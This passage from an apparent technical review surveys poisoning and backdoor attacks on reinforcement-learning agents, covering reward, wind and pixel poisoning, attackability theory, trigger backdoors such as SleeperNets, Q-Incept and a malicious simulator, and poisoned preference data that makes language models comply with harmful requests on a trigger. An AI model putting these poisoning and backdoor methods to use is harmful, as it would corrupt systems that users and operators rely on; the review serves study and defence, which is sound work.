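In LunarLander, the attacker could change the strength and direction of the wind once every 80 training episodes. The spacecraft was supposed to land between two flags, but the attacker wanted it to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. By the encoder's measure, a DQN victim's behaviour was almost identical to the target after two changes, and a PPO victim's similarity to the target passed 90% after three. An attack learned on either algorithm also worked on the other, and on a slower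 learner after ten changes. The trained DQN and PPO agents continued to hover in the original environment.

Xu and colleagues call this a "double-black-box" attack because the attacker starts without knowing either the learner or the environment. But the attacker must first practise on resettable proxy learners in an environment that responds to wind in the same way. Even for the grid, this took about 23 hours on a graphics processor. Wind also suits this target because an upward wind makes landing harder. No theorem identifies which policies an attacker could force with wind alone, and many probably cannot be forced this way.

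### Pixel changes that failed to transfer

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, narrow the target to a single state. The attacker wants an agent to play an Atari game normally until it reaches a chosen frame, and then take a chosen wrong action. The attacker changes only the pixels of some training frames, not the rewards or actions.

The method, gradient alignment, manipulates the direction in which a training batch moves the network's weights. The attacker calculates which direction would make the wrong action more likely in the chosen frame, then adjusts the pixels until the batch moves the weights in a similar direction. The network shifts towards the wrong action while it appears to learn from ordinary play.

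In Breakout, a game with four actions, changing colour values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough to induce each action without making the agent play worse. Seaquest, which has 18 actions, was harder to attack. Clean agents chose "up, right and fire" in the target frame 72% of the time. After the attacker altered a quarter of the training data by up to 8 colour levels, agents chose "left" 93% of the time or "down" 66% of the time, depending on the target action. Their average scores fell from about 1,700 to between 840 and 950 for the three target actions least like the original. An operator might notice such a drop without noticing the altered pixels.

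The attacker needs to read the victim's weights throughout training. The victim's algorithm, PPO, soon discards old experience, so the attacker has to keep calculating new changes to the training frames for the current network. The attack failed when Foley and colleagues calculated the changes on one Breakout agent and used them against another. They altered every training frame by up to 8 colour levels, but the second agent took the desired action 0% of the time for all four targets.

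This was an early experiment on one game, so it doesn't prove that such attacks can never transfer. But the contrast with the wind attack makes sense. Changing the wind changes which policy is best, and any competent learner will tend to find that policy. Gradient alignment leaves the best policy much the same and depends on the current weights of one network, which another network doesn't share. (Foley and colleagues also tested a watermark that triggers the wrong action in any frame, which makes the attack a form of backdoor, the subject of a later section.)

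### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know or have | Full target policy? | Largest environment in targeted tests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive target attack | Rewards | The target policy, and each state and action as it occurs | Yes | HalfCheetah and Walker2d | Yes, if the learner is efficient and Δ is large enough |
| VA2C-P | States, actions or rewards in selected batches | The learning algorithm, and in one version the network's weights | Yes, but tested only with a constant action | LunarLander; Swimmer in a later comparison | None |
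| Transferable environment poisoning | Terrain heights | The environment's transitions and a proxy learner | No, only chosen states | Small grid | None |
| Its 2022 successor | Wind or terrain heights | Examples of the target behaviour, and proxies to practise on | No, a target trajectory | LunarLander | None |
| Gradient alignment | Pixels in training frames | The network's weights throughout training | No, one state or a watermark | Seaquest | None |

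The adaptive target attack has the widest reach and needs the least knowledge of the victim, but it requires direct access to the rewards and can change them substantially. An attacker without that access must accept a narrower target or learn much more about the system.

Newer work has not clearly moved targeted attacks into larger environments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reviewed the field in May 2026 and cites five works on attackers who start without knowing the environment. The most recent, by Li and colleagues, tests its attack in a small maze. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues attacked continuous control tasks in 2026, but mainly to test a theory about which targets an attacker can force with little manipulation.

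### Where target policies come from

The adaptive target attack requires a target action for any state the agent might enter. In a continuous environment, the attacker cannot list these actions one by one and needs a rule or program instead. A simple rule, such as always going right, seldom describes a useful behaviour. Making a robot run backwards, for example, takes a coordinated sequence of joint movements that few people could specify by hand.

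Attackers usually obtain a target policy by training an agent of their own. Xu and Singh trained agents and saved their policies as medium and expert targets. In the wind attack, the attackers designed rewards that produced hovering. The backwards-running target of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues came from an agent trained on altered rewards.

The attacker could instead give the victim the altered rewards that the last method uses to teach an agent to run backwards. The total change to the victim's rewards would then keep growing, as it does whenever an attack changes the rewards for target actions. For example, if the reward equals forward speed, a robot running backwards at 5 metres per second receives −5 per step, and the attacker has to turn this into +5, a change of 10, at every step. The adaptive target attack changes nothing while the robot matches the target exactly. However, the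 altered rewards would work with any way of running backwards, while a target policy requires one particular sequence of joint movements, which may be harder for the victim to learn.

Training a target policy also requires the original environment or a good simulator. This weakens the claim that the attacker needs to know nothing about the environment, since the penalty rule requires no such knowledge but a useful target policy usually does. A trained target policy is also reliable only in states like those it encountered in training. A victim that is still learning will reach other states, where the target policy returns more or less arbitrary actions and the attacker penalises the victim for not taking them.

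An attacker can relax the target by accepting several actions in each state. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that one optimisation problem can cover a set of target policies, but only if they all visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to check each policy separately, because the victim might take the first action of one policy and reach a state that another policy never visits and where the attacker can't make the desired action best.

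A victim can also act much like the target without producing the intended result. In CartPole, victims of the adaptive target attack took a different action from the expert target on 24% of steps, and a few badly timed mistakes can make the pole fall. An attacker who wants a particular outcome would do better to measure that outcome directly, for example by checking whether the spacecraft hovers.

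### Attacks that only aim to do harm

An attacker who just wants the agent to perform badly doesn't need a carefully designed target. Sun and colleagues argue that such untargeted attacks are usually harder, because the attacker first has to find out which behaviour is bad and then teach it. That is true if the attacker wants the worst possible behaviour. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) avoids the search, since random behaviour is usually bad enough.

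The "action inducing" attack generates a random policy and penalises the agent for straying too far from it. With a finite list of actions, this is the same penalty rule as in the adaptive target attack with a random target, but here the attacker only wants the agent's performance to drop and doesn't care whether it copies the policy. The "action evasion" attack instead penalises actions close to the random policy. In a maze where only one route leads to the exit, this will probably rule out an essential turn. In an open maze the agent can find a detour, so inducing random actions does more harm.

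Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on eight control tasks and six learning algorithms, changing between 0.5% and 20% of the rewards. They judged each attack by the best policy the agent found at any point in training, which is a demanding test for the attacker. Both attacks usually lowered performance substantially, with exceptions such as one DQN variant in LunarLander. Changing the rewards at random steps had little effect. If all episodes have the same length, such changes shift every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

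Other untargeted attacks depend on timing or on how the agent is trained. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the attacker waits until the agent is doing well and then shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma et al. (2024) attack agents that train separately and combine what they learn, and report lower performance across a range of tasks. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack on agents that learn from stored data, which makes good strategies in the data look bad and poor ones look better.

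Yu et al. (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, poison the stored rewards so that the agent performs normally after its initial training but gets much worse when it continues learning in a live environment. Testing the agent between the two stages would therefore not reveal the problem.

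## When a policy cannot be forced cheaply

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker can change a reward by any amount. Real attackers often face limits. A platform may accept only ratings on a fixed scale, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the total change small. Under such limits, an attacker cannot force some target policies, even on an agent with no defences.

### A cap on each reward change

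Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, and ask how large Δ must be to force a target policy on a Q-learner. Let Q⋆ be the Q values of the optimal policy in the original environment. If the attacker raised every reward by Δ forever, every value in Q⋆ would rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

In the long run, no attack can move an entry in the agent's table more than Δ/(1 − γ) from its value in Q⋆. The proof compares the agent with two hypothetical copies that go through the same states and actions. One copy receives every reward plus Δ, and the other every reward minus Δ. A higher reward never lowers an entry in the table, so the real agent's entries always lie between those of the copies. The copies' tables converge to Q⋆ + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q⋆ − Δ/(1 − γ), provided the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

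To make a worse action look better than a good one, the attacker can raise one entry and lower the other, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) · (the smallest gap in Q⋆ between the best and second-best actions in any state)

Δ₂ = ½(1 − γ) · (the largest gap in Q⋆ between the best action and the target action in any state)

If the cap is below Δ₁, the agent ends up with the original optimal policy whatever the attacker does. If it is below Δ₂, the attacker may be able to change some of the agent's choices, but the agent will always reject the target action in at least one state.

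A third threshold guarantees success. The attacker uses the construction that Ma and colleagues applied to stored data, raising the Q values of target actions and lowering the others by the same amount. A shift of Δ/(1 + γ) each way keeps every reward change within Δ, so the attack works if Δ exceeds

Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) · (the same largest gap as in Δ₂).

For the five-state chain, Zhang and colleagues calculate that Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132. These values fit a chain in which a 0.1 penalty also applies to the last step, so that reaching the goal gives 0.9. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal because the attacker wants to change the agent's choice only at the left end, where the gap between the two actions is smallest.

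Neither guarantee applies when Δ is between 0.0069 and 0.132, but the chain is simple enough to calculate the limit directly. The attacker does best by adding Δ to the reward for every bump and subtracting Δ from every reward on the way to the goal. Bumping forever then has value −1 + 10Δ, and going right has value 0.385 − 3.44Δ. Bumping is better if Δ is above about 0.103, so a lasting attack needs a cap much closer to the upper threshold than to the lower one.

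In the experiments, attacks with a cap of 0.1 still kept the agent's table correct for most of a run of 100,000 steps, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Δ₃ is not tight. The calculation also shows that Δ₃ is too high. But at a cap of 0.1, going right is still worth slightly more (0.041 against 0), so these attacks would probably have failed in a longer run.

The thresholds suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads the others by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise all three thresholds tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same.

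### Rewards with a fixed range

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that must stay between 0 and 1 even after the attacker changes them. It proves that for some environments and target policies, no non-target-only attack on rewards can work.

A two-step example shows why. The agent first goes left for a reward of 0.1 or right for a reward of 0.5, and then presses one of several buttons. The target policy is to go left and always press the green button, which gives 0.2 in the left room and 0.9 in the right room. The attacker can cut the reward for going right to 0, but may not change the 0.9, because pressing the green button is also the target action in the right room. Going right is then worth 0.9 in total, and going left 0.3.

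The result depends on two features of the definition. Rangi and colleagues require the target action to be best in every state, including the right room, which the target policy never enters. An attacker who didn't care about behaviour there could lower the 0.9 too. The ban on changing rewards for target actions matters even more. Without it, the attacker could force any policy within the reward range by giving 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. So a fixed range makes some policies harder to force, but not impossible.

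Replacing the agent's actions doesn't always work either. Suppose the target action in some state gives 0.2 and the only alternative gives 0.6. If the attacker secretly carries out the target action whenever the agent chooses the alternative, both choices give 0.2. The attacker can't break this tie because there is no worse action to substitute.

An attacker who combines the two kinds of interference always succeeds. Whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent then reaches the same next state as it would have with the target action, but loses that action's reward. In the two-room example, each attempt to go right loses 0.1, so an agent whose regret is 1,000 can make at most 10,000 such attempts.

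The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment, but must control the channel between the environment and the agent. Rangi and colleagues give the example of drones patrolling a conservation area, where poachers might falsify both the commands and the feedback. Against a learner whose regret grows with the square root of T, the total amount of tampering grows at the same rate. No attack can guarantee success with tampering that grows more slowly, because a learner built to resist tampering would defeat it. If the attacker can push rewards outside the range, changing rewards alone is enough, and the amount of tampering still grows with the square root of T.

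### Acting only through another agent

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when the attacker can control only a second agent, the victim's peer, deciding whether any attack can succeed is NP-hard. They show how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, into an environment where an attack exists exactly when the conditions can all hold. Deciding whether an attack exists is hard because the peer's choices affect both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the victim's score multiplies the two.

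If the peer affects only rewards, the visit shares are constant and the problem becomes easy. A linear program finds the largest lead that the peer can give the target policy over all its neighbours, and the attack is possible if this lead is at least ε. In the earlier matching game, where the victim earns 1 for matching the peer and r for doing nothing, the largest lead is r − 0.5. If r is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the attack works. The peer, which normally always plays a, has to play b only 30% of the time.

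An attacker who controls only some of the peer's behaviour can achieve less. If the peer follows its normal policy 70% of the time, it plays a at least that often, so the victim can earn 0.7 by always choosing a. Doing nothing is then better by the margin ε only if r is at least 0.7 + ε. In a navigation task and a stock-control task, Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that as the attacker's influence fell or the margin rose, successful attacks had to change the peer's behaviour more, until the search found none. The search is a heuristic whose success depended on its settings, so these failures don't prove that no attack existed.

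### Total cost in linear environments

An attacker without a cap on individual changes may still need to limit their total. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when a target policy can be forced at a total cost that grows more slowly than training time. They answer the question for linear MDPs, in which a list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes each pair of state and action. At step h of an episode, the reward is

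r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h,

where the vector θ_h gives the weight of each feature. The probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features, and as a result so are the Q values. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has a feature of its own.

An environment is attackable for a given target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack keeps both its total cost and the number of episodes in which the learner departs from the target sublinear in T, the total number of episodes. Departures count only in states that the target policy visits. An environment that isn't attackable is called intrinsically robust.

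When rewards are computed from shared features, an attacker may be unable to change one reward without changing another. Suppose a shop's recommendation agent can offer a box of tea, a box of coffee or a small mixed box, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) for the amounts of tea and coffee. Tea is worth 0.7 and coffee 0.3, so the mixed box gives a reward of 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3. An attacker wants the agent to offer the mixed box but leaves that box's reward unchanged, to avoid having to alter it every time the agent offers the box. The values of tea and coffee must then still add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. At least one of the large boxes will therefore give a reward of 0.5 or more, which is higher than the mixed box's 0.3.

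The test for attackability is a convex program. The attacker chooses poisoned weights θ†_h and a margin ε so as to

maximise ε

subject to Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every other action a,

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,

and ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d,

for every step h and, in the first two conditions, every state s that the target policy visits at that step. Q† stands for the Q values under the poisoned rewards. The three conditions make the target action the best by at least ε, keep its reward at the true value, and limit the size of the poisoned weights. For a fixed target policy, Q† is linear in the weights, so standard software can solve the program when there are finitely many states and actions.

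Let ε⋆ be the largest achievable margin. By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if ε⋆ is positive. For the mixed box, ε⋆ is −0.2, which the attacker reaches by making both tea and coffee look worth 0.5. The coffee box is a feasible target because the attacker can make tea look worth as little as −1.38, which puts coffee ahead of both alternatives by at least 0.62.

### Why the sign of the margin decides

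If ε⋆ is positive, the solution of the program is an attack. The attacker leaves the reward alone while the agent follows the target policy, and replaces it with φ(s, a) · θ†_h after any other action or in a state the target never visits. Every departure from the target then loses at least ε⋆, so by the earlier regret argument the number of departures is at most the regret divided by ε⋆. Limiting the size of the weights also limits the size of each change to the reward. With coffee as the target and a regret of 1,000, the agent would offer another box at most about 1,600 times, and the changes would add up to at most about 3,300.

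For the other direction, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that no cheap attack can keep on the target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q values to its experience by least squares and adds a bonus to actions whose values are still uncertain. The proof assumes that a cheap attack succeeds even though ε⋆ is negative, and derives a contradiction:

1. The learner takes the target actions in almost every episode, while the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average false reward per visit shrinks to zero, so the learner's estimates for the target actions approach the true values.
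2. Whenever the learner chooses a target action, its estimate plus its bonus must be at least as high as any other action's. The bonus for the target action shrinks with experience, so in the limit the estimate alone has to be at least as high.
3. The learner's estimates correspond to a set of reward weights that satisfies the program's conditions with a margin of at least zero. This is impossible if the largest achievable margin is negative.

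In the shop, an agent that keeps offering the mixed box learns that tea and coffee are together worth 1. It must then believe that at least one of the large boxes is worth 0.5 or more, so it tries that box. The attacker can punish the attempt, but this only makes the agent expect more from the other large box.

This proof covers negative values of ε⋆. The argument for the boundary case, ε⋆ = 0, is shorter and applies only to attacks of the kind the program describes. The learner in the proof regularizes its weights much more strongly than standard LSVI-UCB, by an amount that grows during training, and its regret bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

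"Intrinsically robust" can also be read as claiming more than the theorem proves, since an environment counts as robust if even one learner resists the attack. If the shop's agent kept a separate entry for each box instead of using the features, the attacker could lower the tea and coffee entries independently and make the mixed box look best by about 1.5. The customers and the true rewards would not change, so the protection comes from the learner's features as much as from the environment.

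Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect the theorem to the earlier limits by calculating that ε⋆ is −0.1 for one of the environments in which Rangi and colleagues showed that reward attacks fail. They also argue that replacing the limit on the weights with a cap on each reward change recovers the threshold Δ₃. This second connection is looser, because the attack behind Δ₃ raises the rewards for target actions, which the program does not allow. On the chain, the attacker would have to lower the reward for going right at the left end by about 1.39 to leave the bumps unaltered, which is about ten times the cap of 0.132.

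### Continuous spaces and unknown environments

For continuous spaces, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the program's conditions to hold almost everywhere the target policy goes. Apart from the problem with continuous actions described earlier, the proof needs adapting for continuous states because it uses the number of states, which becomes infinite, and the smallest probability with which the target policy visits any state-action pair, which is normally zero.

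The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues design a two-stage attack for an attacker who knows only the features. During the first T₁ episodes, the attacker looks for reward weights that favour the target actions and uses them to steer the learner towards the target policy. This requires changing the rewards for target actions too, but the attacker sees each true reward before replacing it. Once the learner mostly follows the target, the attacker can use these true rewards to estimate the target policy's Q values.

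In the second stage, the attacker solves another convex program for penalties that put every other action behind by a margin and cost nothing when the agent takes the target action. A temporary correction to the rewards for target actions makes up for the false ones that the learner received earlier. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total cost is at most

H·T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · |S| · (√(T·T₁) + T/√T₁),

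where H is the number of steps in an episode. A longer first stage costs more itself but gives better estimates. The best balance is to make T₁ proportional to √T, and the cost then grows with T^(3/4). If training lasts 10,000 times as long, the bound on the total cost is 1,000 times higher, so the average cost per episode falls to a tenth.

The guarantee has many conditions:

- The attacker has chosen a set of states in which every episode starts and which no action leaves.
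- The learner's experience covers the features well enough for reliable estimates.
- All altered rewards stay between 0 and 1.
- Both stages find a margin of at least the order of 1/|S|.
- A suitable correction for the early false rewards exists.
- The learner belongs to the UCRL family, and its regret stays low when the rewards change between stages.

The proof assumes the last of these properties about regret instead of deriving it. The bound is also very loose. For an environment with 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the formula without its constants falls below the maximum cost of 10 per episode only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

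If either stage fails to find a margin, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". As Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge, this means only that their construction failed with the available data. A different set of states or a different kind of attack might still work.

### Tests on learned features

To test the theorem, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural-network method called CTRL to learn approximately linear features for three MuJoCo tasks (simulated control problems). The target policies were to run backwards in HalfCheetah, climb the wrong hill in MountainCar, and hold a pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright.

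CTRL's training is random, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features. The convex program classified some of these versions as vulnerable and others as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and attacked a learner in each for up to 20,000 episodes. They also included FrozenLake, a small grid task with a finite table, where the target policy was to avoid the original goal.

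Two tests assessed the outcome. The cost test fitted a straight line to the total reward change early in training and checked whether the later total stayed below that line. The behaviour test checked whether the agent did roughly what the attacker wanted, for example whether HalfCheetah's average speed was negative. The table shows how often each test agreed with the prediction.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost slowed | Predicted vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Predicted robust: cost did not slow | Predicted robust: target behaviour did not appear |
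|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

On the three MuJoCo tasks, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the versions predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88% to 95% of those predicted to be robust. The program therefore separates easy cases from hard ones well, at least for this attack, but a designer who relied on a prediction of robustness would still sometimes have seen the attacker's behaviour.

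Both tests are lenient. If the cost per episode fell to half its early level and stayed there, the total would stay below the line while still growing in proportion to time, which is what the theory counts as expensive. A robot can also have a negative average speed without following the target policy closely. And the failures in the robust versions concern the researchers' own white-box attack, which relies on the same convex program that had just found no positive margin. They don't show that every other cheap attack would fail too. (The researchers also ran the adaptive target attack of Xu and Singh as a baseline.)

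Further plots show the victim's policy approaching the target in vulnerable versions and staying away from it in robust ones. These plots are weaker evidence because they measure the distance between the two neural networks' weights instead of comparing their actions. Two networks can have very different weights and behave identically, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order. Small differences in weights can also lead to different actions. The researchers chose this measure because comparing the policies' outputs takes more computation. The percentages in the table don't depend on this measure.

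The most important limitation is that the test can judge the same task both vulnerable and robust. For HalfCheetah, the verdict depends on which features CTRL happened to learn. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution against applying a verdict to the original environment, yet in their conclusion they describe the test as predicting attack success there. They also note that features from different runs become more alike as CTRL's training converges, and they stopped training early to get enough variety. Some of the robust versions may therefore have poor features. A learner with poor features might fail to learn any policy well, including the attacker's, so a fair test would check that the same learner can learn the original task well when nobody attacks it.

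A separate experiment measured how errors affect the verdict, using artificial linear environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With noise added to the reward weights, the verdict stayed correct in at least 98% of the environments where ε⋆ was above 0.1 or below −0.1. When ε⋆ was between these values, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transitions never changed a verdict, but even a little noise in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, often did.

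## Attacks that act only on a trigger, and language models trained by reinforcement

A backdoored agent does its job normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a delivery robot might work without fault for months and then accelerate whenever it sees a certain sticker. By contrast, an agent that always follows the attacker's target policy is easy to catch, because its owner can see it misbehave.

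### A target policy on an enlarged state space

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that closely matches a clean policy on ordinary inputs and the attacker's target on inputs with the trigger. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express this as a Markov decision process. For each ordinary state s, they add a state δ(s), which is the same state with the trigger in it. At each step of training, the agent sees the triggered version with a small probability β. The target policy is then

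π†(s) = an optimal action in the original environment, for every ordinary state s,

π†(δ(s)) = a⁺, for every triggered state δ(s),

where a⁺ is an action of the attacker's choice.

Written this way, a backdoor is an ordinary target policy in an environment with twice as many states. The equivalence with teaching also holds. A teacher who wants a robot to work except when an alarm sounds has the same problem, with the alarm as the trigger.

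The attacker needs more access than in attacks without a trigger. States containing the trigger don't occur in the original environment, so the attacker has to alter the agent's observations during training, usually along with its rewards, and show it the trigger again after deployment. Rathbun and colleagues use the term "policy replacement" for attacks that force a policy in every state, such as those of Rakhsha and colleagues, which don't alter observations.

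The two parts of the target also interfere with each other. The attacker doesn't need to know the best action in ordinary states, because the agent learns it from the true rewards. But the agent moves between ordinary and triggered states, so false rewards in one kind of state affect values in the other. Suppose a short route to a goal takes 2 steps and a long one takes 10, the trigger appears on one step in ten, and the agent gets a bonus of 10 each time it obeys. The bonuses add 2 on average to the short route and 10 to the long one. Unless the long route's true reward is at least 8 lower, the agent will take it, and its owner may notice the detour. In a neural network, shared weights also link the two kinds of state.

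Triggered states are so rare that a margin on the policy's score would require very large Q gaps in them. The theory of backdoors instead requires only that a⁺ have the highest Q value in every triggered state. It also usually measures the attacker's effort by β, the share of steps altered, rather than by the size of the changes.

### TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. The attacker adds the trigger to a few observations and sets the reward to +1 if the agent then takes a⁺ and −1 if it doesn't. A stronger attacker, such as a company the victim pays to train the agent, can also replace the agent's actions. In the game Breakout, backdoored agents lost a life after about 25 steps with the trigger on screen, compared with 723 for a normal agent.

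These fixed rewards don't always work. Suppose that in a triggered state the target action a⁺ leads to a state worth 1, another action leads to a state worth 5, and the discount is 0.9. Then a⁺ is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the other action is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so the agent ignores the trigger. A larger fixed reward would help, but it would also make detours like the one above more attractive. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for some environments no fixed reward achieves both goals.

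SleeperNets, their own attack, adjusts the reward to the situation. After an episode ends, it estimates the value of the next state and subtracts that from the reward in the triggered state. In the example, this makes the target action worth exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The attack also corrects the reward one step earlier so that meeting a trigger doesn't change the value of the preceding state. If the value estimates are exact, a policy is optimal in the poisoned environment only if it always takes a⁺ in triggered states and is optimal for the original task everywhere else.

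The weakness of SleeperNets is that its rewards grow with the values they have to cancel. In the game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) therefore keep every reward within its normal range. Their attack, Q-Incept, looks for steps at which the agent acted well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with a⁺. The agent then credits a⁺ with a good result that another action produced.

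Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and a⁺ ends the episode. At a discount of 0.9, the first action is worth 9, and no reward between 0 and 1 can make a⁺ worth more than 1. If a⁺ appears to lead to the same state as the first action, it is worth up to 10. The proof gives the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets, but it assumes that the attacker knows which action is best. The practical version of the attack estimates this from the agent's experience.

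| Attack | What the attacker alters | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards, and in one version actions | None | Target action 99–100% of the time in six Atari games, with as little as 0.025% of training states altered |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards, after each episode | Both goals, if the learner finds an optimal policy and rewards can take any value | Target action 100% of the time in six environments, with at least 96.5% of normal performance |
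| Q-Incept | Observations, rewards within their normal range, and recorded actions | Both goals, if the learner finds an optimal policy and the attacker knows the best actions | Target action 100% of the time in five of seven environments, 93% and 62% in the others |

When Rathbun and colleagues applied the same reward limits to SleeperNets, it still reached 100% in Breakout but only 0% to 87% in the other six environments. The hardest case for Q-Incept was a motorway task in which all rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Q-Incept reached 62% there by altering 10% of the steps, a far larger share than in the other tasks.

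All these tests use the same target action in every state. They show that an attacker can reliably attach one action to a trigger, which is much easier than attaching a policy that has to react to its surroundings. The SleeperNets paper mentions one attack, BackdooRL, that teaches a whole policy, but its attacker has complete control over training.

### Backdoors planted through a simulator

Many simulators return only the next state, and the victim's own program computes the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that the maker of such a simulator can plant a backdoor without changing the rewards or even seeing them. If the agent takes an action other than the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator carries out random actions for a while, which lowers the reward the victim's program computes. If the agent takes the target action, the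 simulator continues as though the trigger had never appeared.

This attack, called Daze, alters transitions, like the attacks on small finite environments. It similarly requires states to differ enough in value that a bad transition lowers the agent's return. Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which holds for almost any useful task. When actions are continuous, they aim for actions close to the target, as Xu and Singh do. They also triggered the backdoor in a physical robot trained on the simulator, and the robot accelerated into a collision at a crossing. They describe this as the first such transfer to real hardware.

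*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real attacker can often alter only some of a physical robot's inputs. The theory assumes the attacker chooses the whole triggered state, so its guarantees don't directly cover this case.

An agent can also have a backdoor even if nobody poisoned its environment. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) plant one backdoor by editing a network's weights after training, and another by tampering with a software component that stores the agent's experience. The second survives retraining as long as the component stays in use.

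### Language models: the text so far is the state

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to list in a table or assign target actions to individually.

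When a language model learns to write single responses, an attacker cannot poison the transitions, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The attacker can still poison the prompts (which set the starting states), the responses the model learns from, and the rewards or preference labels.

### Poisoned preference labels

Theory gives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to teach a chosen policy. Backdoor experiments have a looser goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough in earlier attacks of this kind.

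Most of those attacks used one fixed word or phrase that ordinary users would seldom type. Dutta and colleagues instead aim for a backdoor that activates on a whole class of requests, defined by subject and tone. Their attacker has the access of a dishonest annotator, who can edit a small share of the prompts and swap the preferred and rejected responses but can't see the model or its training settings. The attacker maximises the probability of a harmful response to requests in the class while keeping that probability below a small threshold for normal requests.

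The victim model first learns by supervised fine-tuning, imitating example responses, and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The attack worked better than fixed triggers on wordings the model had not seen in training. This makes the attack more dangerous in one respect, because users who had never heard of the backdoor could set it off.

### Poison in successive stages

Different people often supply the data for different stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attackers poison more than one stage. They used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. It then went through either DPO or reinforcement learning, which used the PPO algorithm and a reward model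 fitted to human preferences.

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 of them, made the fine-tuned models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later preference training on clean data reduced the compliance rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone.

With DPO, poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning one. On the smallest model, altering 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, while altering 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the numbers of altered examples may differ a lot. Altering 2% of the preference pairs alone also gave 100%.

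With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the refusal examples. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Both were probably needed because PPO learns only from responses that the model itself generates. A poisoned reward model can favour harmful responses, but this has no effect if the model always refuses. Poisoned fine-tuning makes harmful responses common enough for PPO to reinforce.

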